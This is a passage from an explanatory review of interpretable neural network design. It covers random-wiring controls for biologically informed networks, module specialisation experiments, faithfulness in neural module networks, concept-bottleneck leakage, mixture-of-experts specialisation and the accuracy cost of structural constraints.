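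None of the 15 models predicted significantly better with the real pathways than with random wiring. Twelve showed no significant difference, and three (MPVNN, DeepKEGG and PathDNN) did better with random wiring. Caranzano and colleagues used settings chosen for the real pathways, which if anything should have put the random versions at a disadvantage. For five of the models, they also tried 30 random wirings and found that the first one had not performed unusually well.

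The researchers removed the most informative features step by step to test whether a few very informative genes had made the task so easy that any wiring would work. The two versions still performed about equally well.

At least one comparison favours the biological connections. Selby and colleagues report that Pedersen and colleagues found a clear drop in accuracy when they gave P-NET random connections. They also report, however, that DrugCell only did about as well as a black-box network of equal depth and sparsity. The disagreement over P-NET may come from how the random networks were made. Scattering connections evenly removes the highly connected nodes as well as the biological structure, whereas Caranzano and colleagues kept the number of connections per node the same.

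The P-NET team has since published its own comparison in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* (Glettig, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They write that a new version of P-NET had the highest accuracy, with a median AUC of 0.91, but their caption for the figure with these results describes the sparse and traditional models as performing similarly. The caption is probably the safer summary, because each test set contained only about 100 tumours, which gives the AUC of a single test a standard error of roughly 0.035.

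### What would a tie show?

If a randomly wired network predicts as well as one wired from Reactome, the biological knowledge does not explain the accuracy. The accuracy is then not evidence that the nodes represent their pathways, though it is often cited as such. Elmarakeby and colleagues, for instance, showed that P-NET predicted better than fully connected networks, especially with few patients, but the networks differed in both sparsity and biology, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

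The named nodes may still be meaningful even when a network with scrambled pathways predicts as well as one with real pathways. Models with different internals can fit the data equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality, so the network with real pathways might represent something true that the scrambled one represents in another way. The names also match the wiring only in the real network, since the scrambled network's "DNA repair" node doesn't receive the right genes. And with only a few hundred patients, a small advantage for the real pathways may not reach statistical significance.

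Caranzano and colleagues also compared the explanations from models built with real pathways and with random ones. In both versions of PINNet, which predicts Alzheimer's disease, known Alzheimer's genes scored significantly higher than other genes. In DeepKEGG, which predicts whether cancer will return, the top 100 features included 21 known tumour-related ones with real pathways and 20 with random pathways. For two more models, feature rankings from the real and random versions had correlations of 0.40 and 0.56.

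This is a serious problem for the popular practice of checking explanations by asking an expert whether they are biologically plausible. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues, 2023) includes this kind of judgement in its definition of interpretability. An expert looking at the random version of DeepKEGG would find 20 plausible names on its list. Plausible genes show that the model has picked up a signal in the data, but they are very little evidence about the wiring.

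But the comparison covers only genes and other input features. Both versions receive the same features, so it isn't surprising that both can find the informative ones. A visible network is distinctive because its pathway nodes have names, and there is less evidence from random wiring about these nodes. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that a pathway node may combine several unrelated signals, as nodes in ordinary networks do, but they did not test this directly.

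Glettig and colleagues compared the scores of pathway nodes in P-NET and in a randomly wired network over repeated runs. Some of P-NET's nodes had consistently high scores, while the random network's scores were more evenly spread and less stable. They take this as a sign that P-NET's connections represent real biology.

A simpler explanation for the stability is that the random network probably lacked P-NET's highly connected nodes, because its connections, though equal in number to P-NET's, were assigned at random. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that such nodes have high and stable scores even when the labels are shuffled. Shuffling the labels in the new version of P-NET would show how much of the stability remains when there is no biology to learn.

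Glettig and colleagues also trained P-NET to predict whether cancer cells have a mutated TP53 gene, where biologists know what to expect. The top genes were MDM2, CDKN1A and BAX, all closely connected with p53. Two of the top three pathways in the first pathway layer also made sense. The third was "trafficking of AMPA receptors", a process best known from the connections between nerve cells. In a less familiar disease, a reader could not easily tell which of the three pathways to ignore.

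### Do these networks discard false connections?

Pathway databases contain errors and combine observations from many types of cell. A visible network would be more trustworthy if training weakened the connections that do not exist in the cells under study. In *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026) added false connections to test whether this happens.

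Their model, LEMBAS, simulates how signals travel through a cell, from molecules outside it to the proteins that switch genes on and off. Each weight stands for one known interaction. The researchers used two datasets from macrophages, a type of immune cell, and one synthetic dataset for which they knew the true weights. They tested three strengths of weight decay on each dataset. For each of the nine combinations, they trained 50 models and added 100 random connections to each model.

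Weight decay should help because a connection that does not reduce the error is subject only to the penalty, which pulls its weight towards zero. The researchers measured the effect with a ratio that amounts to the average size of the false connections' weights divided by the average size of the others. A ratio of 0 means training removed the false connections completely, and 1 means their weights are as large, on average, as the others.

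The ratio was below 1 in seven of the nine combinations. The exceptions were the two weaker penalties on the larger macrophage dataset, one of which gave the best predictions for that dataset. A researcher who chose the penalty by predictive accuracy, as is usual, would therefore have picked a model that kept the false connections.

Nordenstorm and colleagues write in the introduction that false connections consistently received negligible weights, but these results don't support a claim that strong. Elsewhere they are more careful, calling the test "a necessary, but insufficient, requirement" for trusting such a model. In the synthetic data, models with a lower ratio tended to have weights closer to the true ones, but the correlation was only −0.38. The ratio can also look good when training removes many real connections, as long as it removes even more of the false ones.

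Random connections are probably also easier to discard than the errors in a real database. A random connection usually joins molecules that have little to do with each other, whereas a mistaken database entry is more likely to join molecules whose levels rise and fall together. Such a connection can improve the predictions even though neither molecule acts on the other.

LEMBAS cannot add connections that the database lacks. DASH, a method described by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, can keep such connections. It starts with far too many connections and removes them step by step, based on both the training data and prior knowledge. A setting determines how much weight the prior knowledge gets. In tests on yeast and breast cancer data, DASH still worked when the prior knowledge was incomplete or slightly wrong, but Jonas Fischer, one of its developers, warns that badly flawed knowledge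 biases the result.

### Comparing a node with the thing it is named after

The most direct way to test a node's name is to measure the quantity it refers to and compare the measurements with the node's values. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Bayer, which sells seeds, did this for maize in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*. Their network uses a plant's DNA to predict when it will flower, and each intermediate node represents a gene's *expression*, meaning how actively the plant uses that gene. The nodes that most influenced the prediction correlated strongly with the measured expression of their genes, although the network was not trained to predict these measurements.

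This result is stronger evidence than a list of plausible names, because the researchers could have found no correlation. However, they had used expression data to choose the connections, giving each gene's node only the DNA markers statistically linked to that gene's expression. Many combinations of these markers would correlate with the expression even before training, so the comparison needs an untrained network with the same connections as a baseline. The result also covers only the most influential nodes, so it doesn't show how well the others match their names.

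### Activation and inhibition

A 1 in the mask indicates that a gene belongs to a pathway, but not what the gene does there. MDM4 and TP53 can both belong to the same pathway, even though MDM4 blocks the protein that TP53 encodes. Training may give their weights opposite signs, but nothing requires it to. Selby and colleagues consider this neglect of direction and regulation one of the main limitations of current designs.

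Glettig and colleagues added a layer based on CollecTRI, a database that records whether a regulator activates or inhibits a gene. Accuracy improved only slightly. The median AUC rose from 0.96 to 0.97 for mutations in the gene BRAF and stayed at 0.91 for TP53.

*Knowledge-driven interpretable neural networks provide mechanistic insight* (2026) models the reactions within a pathway analytically, instead of treating the pathway as a list of members. The method picked out immune and metabolic pathways in breast cancer and COVID-19 data. More detailed equations make a node's name more specific and easier to disprove with a measurement, but the name can still be wrong, as the nonsensical but accurate river model showed.

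### How common are these checks?

In 2023, Esser-Skala and Fortelny looked at 25 visible networks. Only one had been trained repeatedly to check its explanations, and only one other, DTox, had been tested by comparing its explanations with those from shuffled labels. DTox's scores still reversed between runs, so a single control is not enough.

Selby and colleagues reviewed 86 papers two years later. Of these, 56 compared a visible network with traditional methods and 54 with neural networks that used no biological knowledge, but only 22 compared it with another visible network. Nearly all of these comparisons measured accuracy. Selby and colleagues concluded that no study had yet shown conclusively that the activity of the named nodes reflects both the data and the built-in biology, and that researchers had run too few experiments with random wiring.

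The computing power required is not a good reason to avoid training P-NET repeatedly. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained 153 copies for their three main experiments, all on an ordinary laptop.

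## Does separate wiring make modules specialise?

In small experiments on artificial tasks with known parts, modules specialise strongly only when very few connections join them. Knowing the parts lets researchers compare each module with the part it is supposed to perform. Biologists can rarely make this comparison with a visible neural network, because nobody has a reliable list of what each pathway node should compute.

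Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, gave a network pictures of two handwritten digits. The network has to return the first digit if both are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise, so the right answer for 0 and 3 is 3. The basic design has two modules, each of which receives one picture. The obvious division of labour is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is even or odd.

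### Reading out, removing and swapping

*Probing* means freezing the trained network and training a small extra network to read something, such as a digit, from one module's internal numbers. Guessing a digit at random is right 10% of the time, so Béna and Goodman rescale the accuracy a to (a − 0.1) / 0.9, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. Suppose a probe of module 1 recognises the module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 28% of the time. The rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.2, and the difference, 0.7, is the module's specialisation. If a probe can read both digits equally well, the module's specialisation is 0.

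A probe shows what information a module contains, which may differ from what the network uses. A probe can even succeed on a module that has learned nothing. In an earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman found that a readout with access to a module's full state recognised digits very well even when the module's internal connections were random, because the state still contained most of the picture. They therefore added a bottleneck of five nodes after each module and retrained only the step from the bottleneck to the output.

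*Ablation* means removing a module and measuring what the network can no longer do. If the network can no longer recognise the first digit but still recognises the second, the removed module was probably specialised in the first. Ablation can miss duplicated work, because if both modules recognise both digits, removing either one may have little effect. It also needs a control, since removing almost any part of a network does some damage. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared each group of nodes they removed with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

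*Swapping* means taking a module's activity from one input and inserting it while the network processes another. Suppose the network is processing 2 and 8, for which the right answer is 2. The researcher replaces module 1's activity with the activity it had for 4 and 8. If module 1 represents the first digit, the answer should change to 4. If the researcher instead uses module 1's activity for 2 and 6, the answer should stay 2, because the first digit is the same and the second is still even.

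Swapping is usually the most informative of these tests. Unlike probing, it shows whether the rest of the network uses the information. It also inserts activity that the module really produces, whereas removing a module can put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training.

Béna and Goodman used probing, ablation and a correlation measure to measure specialisation. For the correlation measure, they held one digit fixed, varied the other and checked how similar the module's activity remained. The three methods gave broadly similar results.

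### How few connections are few enough?

Let p be the share of all possible connections between the two modules that exist. Béna and Goodman measure structural separation with a standard quantity called Q, which for their network is

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

Q is 0 when every node in one module connects to every node in the other, and 0.5 when the modules have no connections at all. In the main experiment, each module has 25 nodes, so there are 625 possible connections in each direction:

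| Share of connections, p | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.18 | about 112 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

Biologists would call a brain with a Q above 0.4 very modular, but at this level the modules of the artificial network were only weakly specialised. All three measures of specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. In the 2021 version, which had 100 nodes per module, the probing and correlation measures did not start to rise until Q passed 0.49. The third measure, based on which weights the network needs to recognise a digit, rose earlier but stayed fairly low until Q reached about 0.4.

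A likely reason is that the loss does not discourage the modules from exchanging more information than they need. Identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, and a few connections can transmit that as easily as the single bit for even or odd. The output design also mattered, because when each module had its own output and the more confident one was used, a single module often ended up producing every answer and so had to recognise both digits.

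In the estate agent's model, p is zero. If the agent added a few connections to improve the predictions, the wiring diagram would still show two separate boxes, but B could learn much of what L receives.

Béna and Goodman then varied the task and the network to see what else affects specialisation:

- When both modules received both pictures, specialisation was much weaker. It appeared mainly when the modules were so small that neither could recognise both digits alone.
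- When the two digits were often the same, the modules did not specialise, because recognising one digit already revealed a lot about the other.
- When the researchers used letters instead, drawn from a different set for each module, specialisation was stronger.

The effect of correlated digits is a problem for most real applications, where different modules usually receive related inputs. Such correlations make it hard to assign credit, and they also seem to weaken specialisation wherever modules can communicate.

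Specialisation also changed over the several steps the network takes to process each picture. It dropped as soon as densely connected modules began to exchange information. In another version, the digits appeared at different moments. While only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it, including the one meant to handle the other digit. The label "module for the second digit" would therefore have been wrong at that step, though roughly right a few steps later.

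These networks are tiny and their task is easy, and larger ones may behave differently. But the task was designed to be easy to divide, which should have favoured specialisation. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (2025) found a similar result on a memory task with two independent parts. The networks mixed the two parts unless training penalised mutual information, which is how much the activity of one group of nodes reveals about the activity of another. Networks performed about equally well with and without the penalty, so separating the functions did little to improve performance on the task.

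### Can training find the right division by itself?

Béna and Goodman assigned each module a digit and gave it the picture of that digit. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether modules can learn to divide the work through training when each one receives the whole input.

Their simplest task gives the network two random inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a label c for the rule that applies. Each rule is a different weighted sum. With two rules, for example, the right answer might be

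y = 2x₁ + x₂ if c = 1

y = x₁ − x₂ if c = 2

A perfectly specialised network has one module for each rule. The researchers compared four designs:

| Design | How the network chooses between modules |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | It has no modules, only one large network |
| Modular | Each module computes its own share from x₁, x₂ and c |
| Modular-op | A gate computes the shares from c alone |
| GT-Modular | The researchers assign one module to each rule |

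The researchers trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, using three types of network and several sizes. Every training step used new data, so a shortage of examples could not explain a failure.

Two kinds of measure were necessary because modules can fail in different ways. *Collapse* means that some modules are hardly used. With R equally common rules and R modules, one collapse measure is

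1 − R × (share of the least-used module)

If four modules each do a quarter of the work, the collapse score is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0. If one module never contributes, the score is 1, and some other module must be handling more than one rule. Choosing modules at random also gives a score of 0, although no module then specialises in one rule. The researchers therefore also measured *alignment*, the distance between how the modules are used and the closest arrangement with exactly one module per rule.

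GT-Modular performed best in most of the comparisons, both on data like the training data and on inputs with a wider range. The ordinary modular network usually did better than the monolithic one, but often only slightly. Its modules collapsed and specialised poorly, and both problems got worse as the number of rules grew. With only a few rules, the monolithic network did about as well as the modular ones and sometimes better.

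The modular network can represent everything that GT-Modular can, including the perfect solution, but training did not find that solution. Restricting the gate's input to c, which contains all the information the gate needs, helped only a little. The competing experts of Jacobs and Jordan did learn a sensible division between "what" and "where", but there were only two tasks to separate, while Mittal and colleagues saw the worst failures with many rules.

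This is a good but narrow argument for letting an expert assign the modules. GT-Modular has the correct number of modules and a perfect label for every example. An oceanographer who separates wave interactions from wave breaking has neither. The experiment also does not test what happens when the expert's division is wrong.

### When a module skips its named step

*Neural module networks* take the idea of named modules further than most designs by translating a sentence into a small program and using one trained module for each kind of step. To check whether "all the dogs are black" is true of a pair of photographs, the program finds and counts the dogs, then finds them again, keeps only the black ones and counts those. The sentence is true if the two counts are equal. Reading the program seems to give a complete explanation of the answer.

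Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the modules perform these steps in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*. In one example, the network correctly answered that not all the dogs were black, although its "find" module had missed one of the dogs. The module had combined finding and filtering in one step. The researchers gave the networks correct programs, so the module's mistake could not have come from the translation.

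For 536 examples, experts marked the objects that each module should have picked out. The *faithfulness* score measures how closely the module's output matches these marks. The highest possible score was 0.89 rather than 1, because a separate program proposes the objects and sometimes misses one.

| Network | Correct answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules with a flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
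| Counter that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counter that handles overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small counter, context removed | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small counter with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The network with the flexible counter answered almost as well as the one without modules, but its modules rarely did the tasks they were named for. The researchers traced this to several causes and tried a fix for each.

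The flexible counter received the image features, so it could find and filter objects without the earlier modules. Training therefore did little to make those modules learn their own steps. The small counter has fewer than 300 adjustable numbers and receives only the earlier modules' probabilities and the objects' positions, not the image features. It can count correctly only if those modules have performed their steps correctly.

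The words also leaked information. In language models, the numbers that represent "car" in "red car" also reflect the word "red", so a module that should find all the cars can pick out only the red ones, which makes the filter unnecessary. To prevent this, the researchers removed the other words before computing the numbers for "car". BMI and height overlapped in a similar way.

Finally, the researchers pretrained the "find" and "filter" modules on other images with marked objects, so that these modules were corrected directly instead of only learning whether the final answer was right. Together, the changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47, about half the maximum, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Faithfulness was 0.71 for finding dogs but only 0.05 for finding safety pins, so a module can do its named job for common objects and fail at it for rare ones.

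The fixes did less harm to answer scores on questions about written passages. Here the measure is an error, so lower is better. Direct training on some of the intermediate steps reduced the error from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised the answer score from 65.3 to 65.7. Another version of the network included a module that could answer without any intermediate steps. Removing that module reduced the error from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

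For photographs, more faithful modules did not cope better with new combinations of steps, and the least faithful network tended to do best. For text, the researchers trained the network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums. Training the modules directly raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3, but it also gave the network extra information about the task, so the improvement may not be due to faithfulness itself.

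### Concepts that carry extra information

A *concept bottleneck model* has named intermediate quantities instead of named steps. One network predicts concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, from the input, and another predicts the answer from these concepts alone. In principle, a person can read the concepts and see exactly what the answer depended on.

The concepts are usually probabilities, and a probability can contain more than its name suggests. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses an example in which a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". If all ten digits are equally common, correct yes-or-no answers settle the question for two of them. For the other eight, both answers are "no", and half of those digits are odd. The best possible accuracy is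 therefore

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

Models that use probabilities can do much better. For example, the concept network might give a 5 a 4% chance of being a 3, but a 6 only a 0.1% chance. A human reader would take both values as "no", but the second network can use the difference to guess that the 5 is odd. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* also illustrates leakage with concepts that are meaningless to a reader.

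*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes extra information about the answer from extra information about other concepts. Information about other concepts is usually less harmful to interpretability and may help the model correct its errors.

Checking the accuracy of the concepts does not reveal leakage, because probabilities of 4% and 0.1% both count as a correct "no" to "is this a 3?". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the model's concepts. If the model's concepts predict the final answer better than the true ones, they must contain extra information. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage directly, as the information about the final answer that the concept probabilities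 add once the yes-or-no values are known.

The simplest fix is to train the concept network without the final answers and round its outputs to yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* states that such a model cannot leak by definition. That is nearly right, but the concept network's mistakes can still lead to correct final answers. If it mistakes some 5s for 3s, the model still correctly calls them odd, but for the wrong reason.

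Rounding can also lower accuracy. In the digits example, it limits a model that predicts its concepts perfectly to 60% accuracy, because "3" and "4" are poor concepts for telling odd from even. Before rounding, the leak hid the fact that the list of concepts was inadequate. An expert who sees accuracy collapse after rounding learns that something is missing from the list, but this does not improve the model.

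Other designs try to keep the accuracy. Some represent each concept as a list of numbers instead of a single probability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this can make leakage worse, because a longer list can hold more information. Others add a side channel that carries whatever the concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing such models to use the concepts alone can substantially reduce their accuracy. That is a fair defence of leakage when people use a model only for its predictions, but with a side channel the concepts no longer fully account for the answer, just as the active groups in InterpretCC did not account for what its gate had used.

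### Language models have no feature groups

Nobody can sort the words of a sentence into separate groups, as an estate agent can with floor area and school quality, because the same word may matter for grammar, facts and tone. Researchers who want modular language models therefore have to encourage a division during training or build it into the model's internal calculations.

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey designs of this kind in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing a part changes the answer. The condition is useful, but the neural module networks with low faithfulness also meet it, because their "find" module influenced the answer even though it did not reliably find things.

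Liu, Gan and Tegmark's *brain-inspired modular training* (2023) encourages modularity by giving every node a position in space and adding a penalty that grows with the size of a weight and the length of its connection. Nodes that work together then tend to end up close together. Béna and Goodman note that networks trained to keep their connections short become structurally modular only with the help of an additional technique. In Liu, Gan and Tegmark's method, that technique lets nodes swap places during training. The resulting network is easier to draw, but its visible clusters may not each have a distinct function, as the experiment with the two digits showed.

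Ordinary training may also produce some specialisation in networks that were not designed to be modular. Hod and colleagues divided image-recognition networks into groups of strongly connected nodes. Unusually many of these groups were more important than random groups, although the average group was not always so. Researchers can therefore use the wiring to decide where to look for a function, but they still need to test each group.

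### Do the experts in a language model have subjects?

Many large language models contain *mixture-of-experts* layers, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small expert networks. This saves computation because most experts are inactive for any given token. Gao and colleagues also list the design as a form of interpretability because a person can see which experts the router chose.

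Researchers disagree about whether experts specialise by subject, as their name suggests, with one handling medicine and another computer code. Some have found that routers send text on certain subjects more often to certain experts. Others have found that the choice of expert depends mostly on the token itself or on grammar.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tried to resolve this by looking at individual nodes inside the experts. They gave six models texts about mathematics, medicine and code, as well as chat and Chinese text. They measured how much each node added to the layer's output, including the weight the router gave its expert. They then selected the most important 6.25% of nodes for each type of text.

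Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these nodes, depending on the model, while samples of different types shared 15% to 24%. Random selections would share about 6%. The models therefore use partly different nodes for different subjects.

However, these nodes are only partly grouped by expert. The researchers looked at the nodes that were important for only one type of text and identified the experts that held unusually many of them. For a typical subject, 13% to 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of its exclusive nodes. The router also sent these experts a larger share of the tokens from that subject than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same experts also contained nodes for other subjects. This explains how both sides of the dispute could find evidence, since an expert can process more text from one subject without being limited to it.

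Even nodes that seem to specialise in a subject may instead respond to the format of the text. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with other text in the same category, the two formats shared only about 35% of their important nodes, while two samples in the same format shared 61% to 67%. Somebody who used only multiple-choice questions about medicine could easily conclude that the nodes for answering multiple-choice questions were medical nodes.

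The importance of individual nodes also kept changing during the main part of training, even when the ranking of whole experts looked stable. An expert may therefore keep a label it was given early in training while its contents change.

### Two streams inside a transformer

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) restrict the connections inside a language model more directly. A *transformer*, the usual design for these models, represents each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, *attention* brings in information from other tokens, and a *feed-forward network* then transforms the result. Both add their output to the same list, which makes it hard to tell what each contributed.

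Kerce and Fox split the list into a sum:

x = x_token + x_context

Attention can write only to the token stream, and feed-forward networks only to the context stream. This separates the outputs but not the inputs, because the feed-forward networks read the sum of both streams, as does the part of attention that determines which tokens are attended to. Either stream can therefore influence the other in the next layer, so the structural claim that held for the estate agent's B and L does not hold here.

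Kerce and Fox also restrict communication between *attention heads*, parts of the attention step that each look for their own pattern. Their basic model has 6 heads with 86 numbers each, or 516 in total. Ordinary transformers mix all 516 numbers at four places in the attention step, using 516 × 516 = 266,256 weights each time. Kerce and Fox leave two of these places unrestricted, which help decide which tokens to look at, and restrict the two that handle the content attention passes on. With independent heads, each head transforms only its own 86 numbers there, which takes 6 × 86 × 86 = 44,376 weights each time. A third option, *Kronecker mixing*, lets heads exchange their numbers, but uses only one weight for each pair of heads. That takes 36 weights, few enough to print as a small table.

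The models have 29 million parameters according to the abstract, but about 23 million according to the description of the main set-up. The loss below measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Mixing | Loss | Increase | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
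| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – | 8.9% |
| Kronecker in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Independent heads in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| Independent everywhere | 2.62 | 7.9% | 7.3% |

Kronecker mixing did slightly better than independent heads despite using far fewer weights, which suggests that communication between heads helps more here than extra processing within each one.

The reported increases in loss of 2.5% and 8% would probably be larger if measured against an ordinary transformer, because the unrestricted model in the table already has two streams. In a separate experiment, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or 3.5%. If the increases add up, the totals are about 6% and 11%. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different vocabularies and training lengths.

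Kerce and Fox measured how often each attention head attends most strongly to the person or thing that a pronoun such as "she" refers to. In the model with independent heads, one head did this in 48.3% of cases, while heads in the unrestricted model reached 25% to 30%. This suggests more specialisation, but the best head still missed more than half of the cases, and what a head attends to does not show how the model uses that information.

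Kerce and Fox also removed each stream from a trained model. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. They interpret this as confirmation that the streams have separate functions, but a model could lose accuracy in the same way if both streams did a mixture of everything. The result does show that the model depends more on the token stream, which is unsurprising because that stream starts with the words themselves. Replacing the token stream with random words raised the loss by 28%. The paper describes this as worse than removing the stream, although the increase was smaller.

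A researcher could test the separation better by replacing one sentence's context stream with another's and checking whether only the properties that the stream supposedly represents change. The researcher would first have to specify those properties, but Kerce and Fox describe the stream's role as "contextual refinement", which is too vague to predict a particular change in the output.

Kerce and Fox trained their models on school materials for children, which are more orderly than most text on the internet. They warn that the drawbacks may be greater in models with billions of parameters and more varied training data.

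## How much accuracy does the constraint cost compared with a black-box model?

The drop in accuracy ranges from zero to a doubled prediction error. Restricted connections raised the loss of small language models by 2.5% to 8%, and the rogue-wave model scored about 2% lower than the closest single-module version. The HBV-based hybrid for British rivers scored 0.84, compared with 0.87 for a black box. When data are scarce, a constraint can improve predictions. The result depends mainly on the amount of data and on whether the constraint is correct.

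### Too little freedom and too much

The average squared error of a trained model has three parts. The first is noise in the outcome, which no model can predict. The second, squared *bias*, comes from restrictions that prevent the model from representing the true relationship. The third, *variance*, arises because a flexible model partly fits chance patterns in its training data, which would differ in another sample.

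In the garage example, the additive model B + L gets every price wrong by €5,000 because it has to assign a garage the same value in the centre and in the village. With prices in thousands of euros, the squared error is 25, and collecting more sales doesn't reduce it. The agent could remove this error without knowing which interaction matters by fitting an ordinary regression with an extra coefficient for each of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a building feature and a location feature. Each extra coefficient adds roughly σ²/n to the squared error on new houses, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of sales. If unrecorded differences between houses typically change the price by €50,000, σ² is 2,500 and the extra coefficients together add roughly 25 × 2,500 / n.

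| Sales | Error from the restriction | Error from the extra coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | 125 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 6 |

With fewer than 2,500 sales, the additive model predicts better than the flexible model, even though it wrongly assumes that garages are worth the same everywhere. If that assumption were true, the restriction would not reduce accuracy, and the flexible model could at best match the additive model as the number of sales grew.

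Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, because weight decay and other training settings limit their flexibility without changing the number of weights, but the pattern is similar. In the small Optima travel survey, for example, moving most of the expert formula's features into the network led to overfitting.

Both kinds of error are small here compared with the noise. With 10,000 sales, and ignoring the coefficients that both models share, the typical error is about €50,250 for the additive model and €50,060 for the flexible one, a difference of €190 that few sellers would care about.

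### Rudin's argument from many good models

Noise of this kind is one reason Rudin denies that structure generally reduces accuracy. For a finite, noisy dataset, there is usually a large set of models that predict almost equally well, often called the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand.

Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. An algorithm found a short list of rules in records from Florida, and on those records the rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

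The argument makes a readable model likely in some fields, but it does not prove that one exists, because even a large set of near-best models can consist entirely of complicated ones. The set may also be much smaller when there is little noise, as in recognising a clear photograph. Rudin makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of offences, and acknowledges that finding a small accurate model can be a hard computing problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that methods which explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train.

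Rudin also argues that a readable model helps analysts notice mistakes in the data and improve the next version. A project that starts with a readable model could therefore end up with better predictions. Benchmarks with fixed datasets can't measure this benefit.

If many models fit the data equally well, an accurate, readable one is likely to be among them. However, there may be several, each with a different account of what drives the outcome. It is then doubtful that any one account is the only one that fits, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the model as a description of the world.

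### Sutton's argument from growing computing power

The best-known case against building in human knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). He argues that general methods that use computing power have won in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. Human knowledge can bring improvements sooner, he says, but researchers who rely on it design their methods as if computing power would stay the same. In his chess example, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game.

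Similarly, in hydrology, Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019) report in *Using LSTMs for climate change assessment studies on droughts and floods* that an LSTM trained on large datasets predicted more accurately than the best existing models, which experts had worked on for decades. The LSTM was more accurate even on basins or periods that the other models had been trained on and it had not.

In the garage example, Sutton's argument corresponds to the bottom row of the table. As data grow, the error from freedom shrinks while the error from a false restriction stays. But cheaper computing does not always bring more data. It cannot give a hydrologist more records of hundred-year floods or add answers to the 1998 Swiss travel survey. Sutton's argument is also about performance, so it gives a planner no reason to think that a more accurate network contains the right value of time.

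### Can somebody explain the black box afterwards?

If explanations of a finished black-box model were good enough, nobody would need to accept any loss of accuracy from a constraint. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) mentions SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the features. For each feature, SHAP calculates how much learning its value changes the expected prediction, averaged over every order in which the features' values could be learned.

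Suppose a black box has learned the earlier example y = x₁ + x₂x₃ perfectly, with independent features that average zero. For x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, the prediction is 1. If we reveal x₂ first, the expected prediction stays at 0 because x₃ averages zero. Revealing x₃ then raises it to 1, so the whole increase is attributed to x₃. In the opposite order, it is attributed to x₂. SHAP averages the two orders and gives x₂ and x₃ ½ each. It gives them the same values when both are −1, because their product is still 1.

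The scores add up to the prediction, but they don't show how x₂ affects it. The score for x₂ is ½ both when x₂ = 1 and when x₂ = −1, and in the first case changing x₂ to 0 lowers the prediction by 1, twice the score. In an additive model, the curve for x₂ shows how much such a change alters the prediction.

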